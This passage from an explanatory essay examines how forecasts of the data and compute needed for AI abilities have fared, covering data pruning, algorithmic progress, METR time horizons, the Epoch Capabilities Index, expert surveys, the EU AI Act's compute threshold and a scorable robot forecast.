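If much of a data set is repetitive, a developer can also improve it by discarding examples. Sorscher, Geirhos and colleagues (2022), in *Beyond neural scaling laws*, asked whether this could make error fall faster than a power law as the amount of data grows. They point out that cutting error from 3 to 2 percent can take ten times as much randomly chosen data, because each new example adds less information than the last.

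"Beyond Neural Scaling Laws" analyses a very simple network that learns to sort points into two groups. With n random examples, the network's error falls in proportion to 1/n. If the developer keeps only the hardest examples, those nearest the boundary between the groups, the error at first falls exponentially as the kept set grows. But if the developer always keeps the same share, such as the hardest fifth, the error later returns to the 1/n curve. To sustain the faster improvement, the developer has to keep an ever smaller share of an ever larger pool. When data are scarce, keeping the easy examples works better.

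Experiments with image classifiers, including some on ImageNet, also showed errors falling faster than a power law. However, most of the ten methods the group tested for ranking examples worked poorly on ImageNet. The best of them needed a lot of computing and a label for every image, so the group developed one that needed less computing and no labels and did about as well.

Selecting which examples to train on reduces the number used for training, but the developer still has to collect the whole pool. For example, a car company that trains on 1% of the miles it records still has to drive all of them.

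It is unclear whether the faster improvement holds at large scale. *Data pruning and neural scaling laws* (2023) argues that methods that score each example generally fail when the developer keeps about 30 percent of the data or less. This is a serious objection, because beating the power law requires keeping ever smaller shares. *Why Less is More (Sometimes)* (2025) is more favourable. Its theory specifies when discarding data helps, and its predictions match experiments on artificial data and ImageNet. The theory also accounts for the success of LIMO and s1, two projects that taught language models to reason from small, carefully chosen sets of examples. Those models had already been pretrained on huge amounts of text, so their results don't show that a small set would be enough to train a model from scratch.

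The gain from new data also depends on a model's earlier training. According to *Reusing Overtrained Language Models Saturates Scaling* (2025), the more text a model was trained on in a first stage, the smaller its scaling exponent for data in a second stage, meaning that it improves more slowly as data is added. Two developers can therefore get different gains from adding the same text to different models.

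### Getting more from the same text

Better training methods can raise performance without any new data. In *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 257 million parameters repeatedly on the same 100 million tokens. Its loss on new text was 3.88 with a common setting for weight decay, which pulls parameters towards zero and so discourages memorising. The loss was 3.42 with much stronger weight decay and other settings tuned to match. The same improvement would take roughly two to four times as much fresh text under the data laws of Kaplan's and Hoffmann's groups, although those laws describe different data and a single pass through it.

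The group gained a little more by also training models to predict the next token when some of the earlier ones were hidden. They estimate that this helped as much as having about 1.3 times as much text, though it required extra computing. They also found that more text helped large models more than small ones. In Hoffmann's formula, which adds separate terms for size and data, the benefit of more text is the same for models of every size.

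Most estimates of algorithmic progress measure compute rather than data. In *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) estimated that the compute needed for a given level of performance had halved about every eight months, with a range of 5 to 14 months. Halving every eight months is a 2.8-fold gain each year, close to the threefold gain that Astral Codex Ten used to correct Cotra's forecast.

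In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) disputed what such a rate means. The earlier work implied that methods had become 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. When they removed individual improvements from small models and added estimates from other studies, they could explain a gain of less than 100-fold. That is at most 1.5-fold a year, compared with the 2.5-fold a year implied by the earlier work.

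Most of the difference has been attributed to scale. The largest single advance was the move from older networks that read text one step at a time to the transformer, the design behind current language models, and its advantage grew with the amount of compute. Suppose two methods do equally well with a small amount of compute, but the exponent that sets how quickly error falls as compute grows is 0.05 for one and 0.06 for the other. When the second method is given a thousand times as much compute, the first needs about 4 times more than that to match it. At a million times, the first needs about 16 times more.

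The group could account for a factor of 6,930 by including gains that grow with scale. The two studies therefore disagree less about the largest models than about small ones. A forecaster who applies the rate from the largest language models to a small project, such as one with little robot data, will probably expect too much from better methods.

The cost of using AI has fallen faster still. Epoch AI estimated in September 2026 that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year (*AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*). Scoring 75 percent on a PhD-level science test cost about 30 cents a question in January 2025 and 0.04 cents less than 18 months later, a 750-fold drop.

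This rate measures the cost of running a finished model, including any savings from cheaper chips and lower prices. That cost can even fall because developers train small models on more text, so the rate shouldn't be used to lower a data threshold measured in words or miles.

### How quickly a fixed number goes out of date

If the requirement for some ability falls by a factor g each year, a threshold that was correct when someone published it is too high by a factor of g^t after t years. It is ten times too high after

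ln(10) / ln(g)

years.

| Measure | Improvement per year | Time until a fixed number is ten times too high |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute, gains confirmed in small models | at most 1.5-fold | at least 5.5 years |
| Training compute for image classifiers | 1.7-fold | 4.4 years |
| Training compute for language models | 2.8-fold | 2.2 years |
| Cost of running a model at a given score | 13-fold | 11 months |

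The growth of the data shortens the wait as well. Suppose an ability needs a thousand times today's data, and training sets grow 2.7-fold a year, the past rate for language models. With unchanged methods, developers reach the threshold in seven years. If better methods also cut the data needed threefold a year, they reach the ability in

ln(1,000) / (ln(2.7) + ln(3)) ≈ 3.3 years

with only about 27 times today's data. The original number was right for the original method but is 38 times too high for the method that succeeds.

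Researchers can only calculate such rates for abilities that some system already has. A forecaster who applies a past rate to an ability that no system has reached is assuming that progress there will be similar. RAND's 275 million miles are the driving needed to demonstrate safety, so an advance in training like KataGo's fiftyfold saving would not reduce them.

### The cases compared

Better methods explain most of the numbers that proved too high. The long tail and the mixture of data explain several that proved too low. Some forecasts failed for other reasons, such as a poor measure of human performance. Several cases have more than one cause, so the middle column of the table is partly a matter of judgement.

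| Forecast | What mattered most | How the number turned out |
|---|---|---|
| Lenat and Feigenbaum, under a million frames (1987) | Composition, since written facts left out much of what a learner needs | Too low |
| Moore, up to ten million hours of speech (2003) | Better methods | Too high for matching transcribers on telephone calls, but probably too low for the methods of 2002 |
| Hsu, a trillion Go positions per second (2007) | Better methods | Too high, though nobody tested it for brute force |
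| Goodfellow and colleagues, ten million labelled examples (2016) | Composition and better methods | Too high for ImageNet photographs, too low for translation |
| RAND, 275 million miles without a death (2016) | None of the three, since it concerns proof | Sound under its assumptions |
| Musk, six billion miles for worldwide approval (2016) | Regulators' demand for other evidence | Too low |
| Pascutto, 1,700 years on one graphics card (2017) | Better methods | Too high for superhuman play |
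| Kaplan and colleagues, saturation near a trillion tokens (2020) | Better methods | Too low |
| Gwern, 2.2 million times GPT-3's compute (2020) | A poor measure of human performance | Too high |
| Finnveden, at least a thousand times GPT-3's compute (2020) | Better methods | Too high |
| Cotra, about 10^31 to 10^38 FLOP (2020) | Better methods | Undecided, but progress in methods was faster than forecast |
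| Villalobos and colleagues, nine trillion words of good text (2022) | Composition, since filtered web pages proved as useful as books | Too low |
| LeCun, no amount of text is enough | Composition | Undecided, though one specific prediction failed |
| Naumann and colleagues, 4,793 hours of driving (2025) | Long tail and errors of fit | Too low by a factor of 1.7, and by almost 3 for turning |
| Goldberg, 100,000 years to collect enough robot data (2025) | Composition and the rate of collection | Undecided |
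| Musk, ten billion miles for unsupervised driving (2026) | Long tail and composition | Too low for customers' cars so far, too high for taxis in limited areas |

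## What a better forecast would use

A developer with a working model, a fixed test and some data can make a usable estimate of how much data is needed if they revise the estimate as results arrive. When the method may change, it makes more sense to forecast the ability itself, or to ask people how likely the ability is to exist by a certain date.

### Collecting data in rounds

Lucas and colleagues, who had found that fitted curves can misjudge the data requirement by a factor of five, also tested a way to limit the damage:

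1. Train the model on up to ten growing subsets of the data already in hand, and record its score each time.
2. Fit a curve to the scores.
3. Find the smallest amount of data at which the curve reaches the target plus a safety margin, τ.
4. Collect that much data, retrain the model and test it.
5. If the model misses the target, add the new result to the fit and repeat, for at most five rounds.

The margin τ comes from an earlier project. The group took CIFAR-10, a set of 50,000 small pictures for which they already had all the results, and simulated the procedure with no margin. They then raised τ until the procedure collected enough data for every target they tried, and used the same τ on other tasks.

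The table shows how much data the procedure collected when it used a power-law curve, divided by the amount the model needed. Each figure is the lowest ratio across all targets, so a figure below 1 means the developer would have missed at least one target.

| Task | One round, no margin | Five rounds, no margin | One round, with margin | Five rounds, with margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying ImageNet photographs | 0.43 | 0.85 | 1.16 | 1.07 |
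| Classifying small pictures in 100 categories | 0.53 | 0.90 | 0.91 | 1.03 |
| Labelling the parts of a street scene | 0.49 | 0.94 | 2.45 | 1.48 |
| Mapping a car's surroundings from above | 0.58 | 0.94 | 24.58 | 1.07 |
| Finding objects in photographs | 1.08 | 1.10 | 6.42 | 2.03 |

Extra rounds without a margin usually stopped just short of the target. With a margin but only one round, one task would have received almost 25 times the data it needed, which could waste a lot of money. With both a margin and extra rounds, the three curves that tend to underestimate collected between 1.03 and 2.5 times the requirement for every target. The arctangent curve already overestimates, so a margin doesn't help it.

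Collecting data in rounds helps because each round adds a measurement closer to the target, which shortens the extrapolation. This can save a lot of labeling time. Outlining one object in a picture takes 15 to 40 seconds, so outlining the cars in 100,000 street pictures with ten cars each takes 170 to 460 days of nonstop work.

These results come from a simulation in which the group read scores off a line through measured results instead of retraining the model each time. They also kept the model and the source of data fixed, while a real developer often changes both between rounds. The procedure can't start until the model shows some of the ability, and if the target is beyond the model's limit, the developer will pay for five rounds of data collection and learn only that the model can't reach it.

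### A probability for each amount of data

*Optimizing Data Collection for Machine Learning* (2022) replaces the single estimate with a probability distribution over the amount of data needed. Its method, Learn-Optimize-Collect, starts like the earlier procedure, with the scores of models trained on subsets of the data. It uses these scores to estimate how likely each amount of data is to be enough, then calculates how large the data set should be at the end of each remaining round of collection. After each round, the developer retrains the model and recalculates the plan.

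A simplified case with one round shows what the probabilities add. Let F(q) be the probability that q examples are enough, c the price of an example and P the cost of missing the target. The expected cost is

c × q + P × (1 − F(q))

and it is lowest where

P × f(q) = c

f(q) is the slope of F, or the chance that one more example produces the capability. The developer should keep buying examples until that chance, multiplied by the cost of failure, falls to the price of an example.

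Two companies with the same evidence can be right to collect different amounts of data if failure would cost one more than the other. Suppose the middle estimate for both is a million examples, with an 80 percent chance that the true figure is between 500,000 and two million (and a bell-shaped distribution on a logarithmic scale). If failure would cost the first company as much as collecting three million examples, it should collect about 1.6 million. If failure would cost the second as much as collecting ten million, it should collect about 2.3 million.

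### Failures per mile and the length of tasks

Both methods assume that the developer keeps roughly the same model. A forecaster who expects the developer's methods to change can measure the ability over time, regardless of the data used in training.

For driving, the obvious measure is failures per mile. Waymo's rate of 0.67 injury crashes per million miles is a better measure of what its cars can do, on the roads where they drive, than any count of training miles could be. But a company can only collect such figures once it has cars on the road, and trends based on few crashes are unreliable. Tesla's driverless taxis had about 18 crashes in their first million miles and six in their second, but these counts are too small to justify predicting two in the third.

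The best-known measure for language models is METR's time horizon. A model's 50 percent time horizon is the length of task it is expected to complete half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. METR explains in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that this measures difficulty rather than the model's working time, since AI agents usually finish such tasks several times faster than people.

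Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, describe how METR got the numbers it published up to May 2026. It wrote 228 tasks, mostly in software, with programs to score the answers. About four professionals attempted a typical task, and METR averaged the times of those who succeeded. For 29 percent of the tasks it had no valid measurement and used an expert's estimate. Each AI agent then tried the tasks several times, and METR fitted a curve to the results:

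ln(p / (1 − p)) = α − β × log₂(t)

Here p is the agent's chance of success on a task that takes a person time t. The constant α is higher for more capable models, and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The left side is zero when p is 50 percent, so

50 percent horizon = 2^(α/β)

80 percent horizon = 2^((α − 1.39)/β)

OpenAI's GPT-2 had a horizon of about two seconds in 2019, GPT-4 about four minutes and GPT-5 a little over two hours. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 reached about five hours in late 2025, and Opus 4.6 about twelve in February 2026. In November 2026 METR published an update with much longer tasks, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Citing press coverage of the update, *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that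 take a person about a working week, and that the horizon is doubling every 3.6 months.

### How extrapolations of task length turned out

With a steady doubling time, the wait for a given horizon is

log₂(target / current horizon) × doubling time

Going from five-hour tasks to week-long tasks of 40 hours takes three doublings. With the seven-month doubling time that METR first measured, a forecaster starting from Opus 4.5 in November 2025 would have expected week-long tasks in August 2027. With a doubling time of 3.6 months, the forecast would have been October 2026, about when they arrived.

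People who used the long-run trend therefore predicted slower progress than occurred. In spring 2026, the newsletter Understanding AI assumed that the length of tasks AI could complete would double every six or seven months, and predicted that AI would complete week-long tasks in 2027.

Ajeya Cotra, who wrote the 2020 forecast based on the brain, gave probabilities in January 2026 for the longest horizon at the end of the year. Her median was 24 hours, with a 20 percent chance of less than about 15 and a 20 percent chance of more than about 40. Less than two months later Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, called this much too conservative and guessed over 100 hours. If the best models were at about 40 hours in November, her first estimate was too low by less than one doubling, and the result was at the upper edge of her range. For her second estimate to be right,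 the horizon would have to more than double again by the end of December. Her first estimate may end up closer than her second, although METR's change of tasks makes the comparison rough.

Forecasters have also expected too much. According to ryan_greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, plans to expand reinforcement learning had supported reasonably compelling arguments for an eight-hour horizon by August 2025. GPT-5, released that month, reached about a quarter of that. The doubling time shortened from 185 days in 2024 to about 135 in 2025, but the horizon made no large jump.

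All these misses are about a year or less, whereas forecasts of the data needed for one ability have missed by factors of a hundred. Part of the reason is that when a quantity doubles regularly, an error in its level shifts the predicted date only a little. If every horizon were wrong by a factor of 2.3, the date for a given horizon would shift by 1.2 doublings, or about four months at the current rate. When a learning curve is flat, an error in level causes a much larger error in the predicted amount of data.

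### What the horizons leave out

The factor of 2.3 comes from *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), which tests how uncertainty in the human times affects the results. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people would move the horizons by that factor in either direction. Taking account of people who tried a task and failed raises the horizons by 28 to 47 percent. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version of the analysis, but it could still be wrong if METR hired more skilled people for the harder tasks, a possibility that remains untested.

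The choice of tasks also matters. When METR (2026) enlarged its set of tasks in January, the estimated doubling time since 2024 fell from 109 to 89 days. In March, METR (2026) reported that correcting a statistical mistake had lowered its estimates of recent models' horizons by up to 20 percent, and older models' by less. The estimates had become more sensitive because the best models could do nearly everything in the set. Cotra gives a 95 percent interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6, and METR warned in May that it could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

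Multiplying the time a task takes people by ten also doesn't always make it harder by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian fitted a flexible curve relating human time to difficulty, and it predicted held-out results better than METR's did. The curve was almost flat between 2 and 30 minutes, so a model needs to improve much less to go from 3-minute tasks to 30-minute tasks than from 30-minute tasks to 5-hour tasks. They don't dispute the exponential growth.

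The most serious criticism is that METR's tasks are tidier than real work, because they come with complete instructions and a program can usually check the answer. The November update added more open-ended tasks, and Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models did worse on them. When models had to design new tests of AI, METR's staff judged none of the designs useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

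*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares METR's time horizons with records of real tasks inside OpenAI and Google. Extrapolating METR's measurements gives a horizon of 26.7 hours at 80 percent success for the best models of September 2026. That is 133 times OpenAI's internal figure and 177 times Google's, so the internal figures are about 12 and 9 minutes. The ratios fall to 33 and 41 when Naam compares the same models on both sides.

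Some of this gap comes from the 80 percent standard. Employees sometimes assign tasks that nobody could complete as described. If 15 percent of tasks were like this, a model would have to succeed on 94 percent of the rest to reach 80 percent overall. OpenAI's report, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), estimates that in October the company's agents completed 46 percent of research tasks that take a person two to four hours. So the 50 percent horizon for OpenAI's research work was probably a few hours, still far below a working week. A forecaster can use METR's trend to predict METR's future results, but needs a separate measurement for any particular job.

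### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Any single test stops being useful once the best models get nearly everything right. Epoch AI deals with this by combining 41 benchmarks into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Each model gets a capability C, and each benchmark gets a difficulty D and a steepness s. The expected score is

1 / (1 + e^(−s × (C − D)))

so a model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50 percent. Epoch works out which benchmarks are harder from the models that took several of them. This links old models to new ones that never took the same test. The units are arbitrary, and Epoch fixed them by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and a version of GPT-5 at 150. To make an index value concrete, Epoch AI also publishes curves that convert it back into an expected score on each benchmark.

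In September 2026 Epoch estimated that the best score had risen about 14 points a year since September 2024. At that rate, the best score would have risen from GPT-5's 150 at its release in August 2025 to about 168 in November 2026. Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 that month, five points above the previous record, and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied it. The trend therefore put a score of 174 about half a year too late.

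Progress may have sped up. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises a METR study of Anthropic. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.) The study found that capabilities had advanced at roughly twice their earlier rate since October 2025 (range 1.3 to 3 times), and attributed most of the acceleration to AI doing AI research. A straight line fitted to the earlier scores could not have predicted this change.

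*General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* compares the index to IQ and argues that its points are not equal steps in ability. If so, practical progress could be speeding up or slowing down even while the index rises by a constant 14 points a year. The index is also harder to interpret than a length of time.

The index doesn't measure whether a model can do a job, either. Epoch tested six models on real tasks from its own office. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of them, including the two at the top of the index, met the standard Epoch sets for employees. Someone forecasting when AI will do a certain job could use the index to predict benchmark scores, but would still need to find out what score, if any, corresponds to doing the job.

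### Asking forecasters for probabilities

People can adjust a forecast for a planned new method or a coming shortage of chips, which isn't possible by extrapolating a trend alone. They can also attach probabilities to dates, which makes it possible to score their forecasts later.

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict, put 172 questions to 80 experts and 89 superforecasters, people with unusually accurate records in earlier contests. One question was about AI winning a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which happened in July 2025. Superforecasters had given that outcome a probability of 2.3 percent, and experts 8.6 percent (Forecasting Research Institute, 2025).

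A common way to score such forecasts is the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where 1 means that the event happened and 0 that it didn't. Lower is better:

superforecasters: (1 − 0.023)² ≈ 0.95

experts: (1 − 0.086)² ≈ 0.84

A forecast of 50 percent would have scored 0.25. One result can't establish poor calibration, because events with a probability of 2.3 percent should happen about one time in 43. But the panel that forecast scores on the MMLU exams had also expected progress more than a year later than it came.

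The Forecasting Research Institute asked a new panel about METR's horizons between 20 April and 11 May 2026. When the survey opened, the longest 80 percent horizon was 1.5 hours. The median forecast for the end of the year was 3.4 hours among experts and 3.5 hours among superforecasters. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model reached 3 hours and 6 minutes on 8 May, before the survey closed.

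The experts' median date for an 80 percent horizon of eight hours was 2030, and the superforecasters' was 2028. Mythos was only 1.4 doublings short of eight hours. At one doubling every 3.6 months, models would reach that horizon around October 2026. The panel had apparently expected the trend to slow sharply, which hasn't happened so far.

The same survey asked about artificial general intelligence, defined as a system that beats a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90 percent of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80 percent chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that such a system exists. If that happens, the median date is 2050, with a 25 percent chance by 2039. Together, the two answers give only about a 40 percent chance by 2050, which people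 who quote "2050" usually leave out. A vote of the panel would settle the question, so the forecast is partly about what its members will find convincing.

Older studies of technology forecasting support using both quantitative trends and expert judgment. *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues, 2013) compared past forecasts with what happened. Quantitative methods were more accurate than qualitative ones, and short-range forecasts more accurate than long-range ones. Experts were best at predicting whether something would happen, while quantitative methods were best at predicting when.

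Nagy, Farmer and colleagues tested formulas for falling costs on 62 technologies in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (2013). Wright's law, in which cost falls as a power of the total amount produced, forecast best. A steady exponential decline over time did almost as well, partly because production usually grew exponentially too. Wright's law has the same form as a learning curve, so this is evidence that power laws in an accumulated quantity can forecast well. But Nagy and colleagues predicted cost from the amount produced, while forecasting a data threshold requires predicting the amount of data needed to reach a given capability, which is harder.

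### Where a fixed number is still useful

A company has to order a specific number of labelled pictures and lease a specific number of cars. If it collects data in stages, it can fix a quantity for each round and set a new one after the next test. Fixed quantities also work for planning how to demonstrate a given level of safety, because the company can calculate the required miles from stated assumptions.

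Lawmakers use training compute and data size to decide which systems to examine. Under the EU's AI Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP is presumed to pose systemic risk. Its developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks, then test the model, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. The developer can argue that its model is an exception. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk, using criteria that include the size of the training data in tokens.

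The best argument for such a threshold is that a developer knows its training compute in advance, so regulators can identify a model before anyone has tested it, and small companies can be sure that they are exempt. Tests of dangerous abilities are more relevant but take time, and a developer can miss an ability by testing badly. The threshold also doesn't have to mark the point at which models become dangerous, because reviewing some harmless models is a modest burden.

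The best argument against the EU AI Act's threshold of 10^25 training FLOP is that it goes out of date. If the compute needed for a given performance falls 2.8-fold a year, an ability that took 10^25 FLOP when the Act came into force in August 2024 would take only about 1.3 × 10^24 two years later. Cheaper chips also let more developers cross the threshold with unremarkable models. Developers can also improve a model by letting it reason for longer, which adds no training compute. The Act allows the Commission to change the threshold as methods and hardware improve, so its usefulness depends on whether the Commission does so. Crossing the threshold is a defensible reason to start a review, but a model below it isn't necessarily safe.

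### A robot forecast that can be scored

Ken Goldberg's claim that general-purpose robots are 100,000 years of data away, at current collection rates, is still open. In hours, the gap is

100,000 × 8,766 ≈ 880 million hours

A fleet of 100,000 robots working nonstop would record 100,000 years of data in one year, while a fleet of 1,000 would need a century. If robot data instead began at one year's worth and doubled annually, the total would pass 100,000 years in about 17 years. The forecast therefore depends mostly on how many robots are working, which an estimate in years doesn't show.

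A forecast also depends on what counts as data. Goldberg considers two substitutes for recordings from real robots. Simulation works well for walking and flying but poorly for handling objects, because an error of less than a millimetre can make a robot drop a glass. YouTube has about 35,000 years of video, but software can't yet recover exact finger movements from it. Goldberg expects neither problem to be solved soon, so the remaining source is recordings from working robots.

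According to MIT LIDS, a laboratory that announced a talk by Goldberg, Ambi Robotics' 22 years of parcel-sorting data amount to 200,000 hours. After that many hours on one kind of job, the machines still drop a parcel a few times an hour.

A version of the claim that could be scored might read as follows.

| Part | Wording |
|---|---|
| Milestone | A robot does ordinary housework in homes that are new to it. |
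| Test | An independent group picks ten chores, such as folding laundry and loading a dishwasher, and tries each once in 50 homes that supplied no training data. The robot completes at least 450 of the 500 attempts, with no remote operator and in at most three times as long as a person needs. |
| Dates | 20 percent chance by the end of 2028, 50 percent by the end of 2031 and 80 percent by the end of 2036 |
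| Robot data used by the first system to pass | 80 percent chance of between 100,000 and 100 million hours, with a middle estimate of 3 million |
| Unit | One hour in which one real robot records its camera images and motor commands, whether a person steers it or it works alone |
| Assumed method | A neural network first trained on text, pictures and video, then mainly on recordings from real robots |
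| Revise if | A developer publishes a learning curve for unfamiliar homes, a system trained on more than 10 million hours fails at least half the attempts, or simulation becomes accurate enough to replace most real recordings |

The probabilities are judgements, because nobody has published a learning curve for this test. The lower end of the data range is below Ambi's total because a network that already recognises household objects may need far fewer examples. The upper end is below 880 million because that figure comes from assuming a robot needs as many hours of data as a language model.

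Each date gets its own Brier score. If no robot has passed by the end of 2028, the 20 percent forecast scores 0.04, and if one has, it scores 0.64. The data range applies only if a system passes using roughly the assumed method and its developer discloses the hours. If the first success comes mainly from simulation, the date forecasts still count but the data forecast is void.

With 500 attempts, chance moves the measured success rate by about 2.6 percentage points either way, and by more if some homes are much harder than others. A robot whose true success rate is 90 percent would pass only about half the time, so developers will probably want a better robot before they take the test. The rules should also limit each system to one official test a year. Otherwise a developer could repeat the test until it got a lucky result.
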